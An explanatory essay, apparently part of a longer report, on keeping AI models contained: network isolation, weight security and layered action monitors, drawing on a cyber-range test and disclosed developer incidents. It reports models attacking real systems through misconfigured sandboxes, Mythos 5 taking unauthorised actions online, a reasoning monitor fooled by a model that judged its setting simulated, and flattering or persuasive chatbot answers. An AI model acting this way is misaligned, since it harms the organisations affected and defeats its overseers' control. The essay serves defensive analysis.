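Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78 per cent under the same conditions, at 95 per cent confidence (0.05^(1/12)). But the conditions favoured the attacker. Nobody was defending the network, the models' cyber safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. A defender would have had a median of 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra, but Cloudflare's staff needed more than a week to notice the intruders in 2023.

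The models were told to attack a company network and were not trying to get out of a research sandbox, so the result is relevant to the damage a model could do after an escape. It isn't a test of zero trust. The network followed many good defensive practices, but these can include patching machines and segmenting the network carefully without checking every request.

The comparison between models matters more for containment, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed against this network every time and its successor never did. A developer therefore can't assume that an enclosure that held the last model will hold the next one. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the test to last "a lot longer". The setup error is also a small piece of evidence about boundaries, since specialists spent five months on this network and it still gave the models access that nobody had planned.

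### The case for strong isolation

Developers can isolate a model without knowing its goals. If a machine has no route to the internet, a model running on it cannot attack anyone there, whether it is reckless, malicious or confused. This is a large advantage while tests of behaviour are so unreliable. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI says it makes isolation central during research because alignment, the work of making a model behave as intended, cannot yet reliably prevent harm by itself. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

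A strict boundary can also keep thieves out. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to attack and describes five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states. For that level, it recommends completely isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave them.

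The second measure, a slow outgoing line, is a modern version of Digital's 1200-baud telnet proxy. It protects a model's weights well but does little to stop the model from contacting someone. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the only outgoing line carries one megabit a second. Copying them out would take about 93 days, long enough for someone to notice. A 500-byte message would take four milliseconds, and the question that OpenAI's agent sent to the chatbot in September may not have been much longer.

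After its own failures, OpenAI moved in the opposite direction from Google and built a stricter boundary. Research tasks now run in sandboxes inside virtual machines, on a network with no internet access. The two decisions are consistent, because Google gave up its privileged network for employees who needed to work from anywhere, and a model in training has no such need. OpenAI's choice is evidence against concluding that perimeters are the wrong tool for AI because they failed for companies.

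Isolation has its own costs. OpenAI says the work has been very expensive and has delayed its research. It paused some training for two weeks in August, kept its largest planned run of one type on hold, and paused again in September. The greater limitation is that a developer eventually wants people to use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides the process into three stages, and isolation is a main protection only in the first:

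| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Its sandbox | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by OpenAI's staff | The internet, internal chat, source code and company systems | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation |

OpenAI describes the move from the first stage to the second as a large change in risk. From the second stage on, the model is much like an employee's agent and needs the kind of checks proposed in designs like Beyond Zero.

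### What layered checks add

A system designed on the assumption that its boundary will fail needs other controls that still work when it does. One of OpenAI's new rules comes close to this principle by requiring that a single compromised task or service should not by itself give a model access to the internet or to other internal networks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and proposes that developers be required to document why a training run is safe before they continue it. OpenAI accepts that such documents cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

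Anthropic checked whether its newer safeguards would have caught the incidents. Its live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The filters that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the main incidents, and the filters from its coding product would have blocked two. These results are encouraging for checks on individual actions, but Anthropic tested the safeguards on attacks it already knew about.

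A further set of monitors reads the model's reasoning after the event. These would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the worst of the four, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Layers of defence multiply each other's protection only when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a developer carries out 10,000 test runs, the boundary is open in ten of them, and the model attacks real systems in eight of those ten. A monitor that stops nine attacks in ten should reduce the number of harmful runs from eight to about one. But it may stop none if it relies on the same mistaken reasoning that led the model to attack.

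Checks on single actions also fail to judge the sequence as a whole, a weakness that Tallam and the designers of AEGIS had also tried to address. OpenAI says that many controls for AI assistants block a forbidden action or ask the user about a sensitive one, and that it has moved towards judging the whole sequence of a model's actions. This takes a lot of computing, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of running the models it covers.

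Layers are also the only protection left when a developer opens the boundary on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes its misconfigured tests from an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

In practice, isolation and checks on each action can overlap. The misconfigured exercises could have had a gateway that allowed connections to the target machine and refused everything else. That would have been both a strict perimeter and a rule of least privilege, with one explicit grant. Instead, the exercises had ambient privilege, as Google's old office network did. Claude had internet access because of its position on the network, although nobody had decided to grant it.

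How much of each protection to use probably depends on how much freedom the AI system has. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as telecoms, banking and defence. They found four ways organisations establish trust in AI, only one of which was containment. They propose that safeguards should match the authority an organisation gives the AI, since too few create danger and too many create needless friction. They have not yet tested this hypothesis, and the interviews took place before the summer's disclosures. The proposal fits OpenAI's three stages, in which the main protections change as the model's reach grows.

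### Harms that no boundary stops

A sandbox that let nothing out would be useless, so every sandbox is designed to let out at least the answers that people read. Suppose an otherwise isolated model writes a program with a subtle flaw. An engineer reviews the program, misses the flaw and installs it on the company's servers. The model never left its sandbox, and the engineer was authorized to install software. NotPetya also got into companies through software they had chosen to install.

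Isolation and access checks do not prevent harmful advice. If someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to stop taking a medicine and gets a wrong answer, an authorised user has received an ordinary message, so there is no escape to prevent and no improper request to refuse. The same is true when a chatbot's flattery leads someone into a bad decision, or when its answer is persuasive but false. Content filters may catch some of these cases, but this requires determining whether an answer is true and good for the person reading it, which is much harder than determining whether a connection is allowed.

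Developers disagree about how far this is their responsibility. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI for removing persuasion from the dangers covered by its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.
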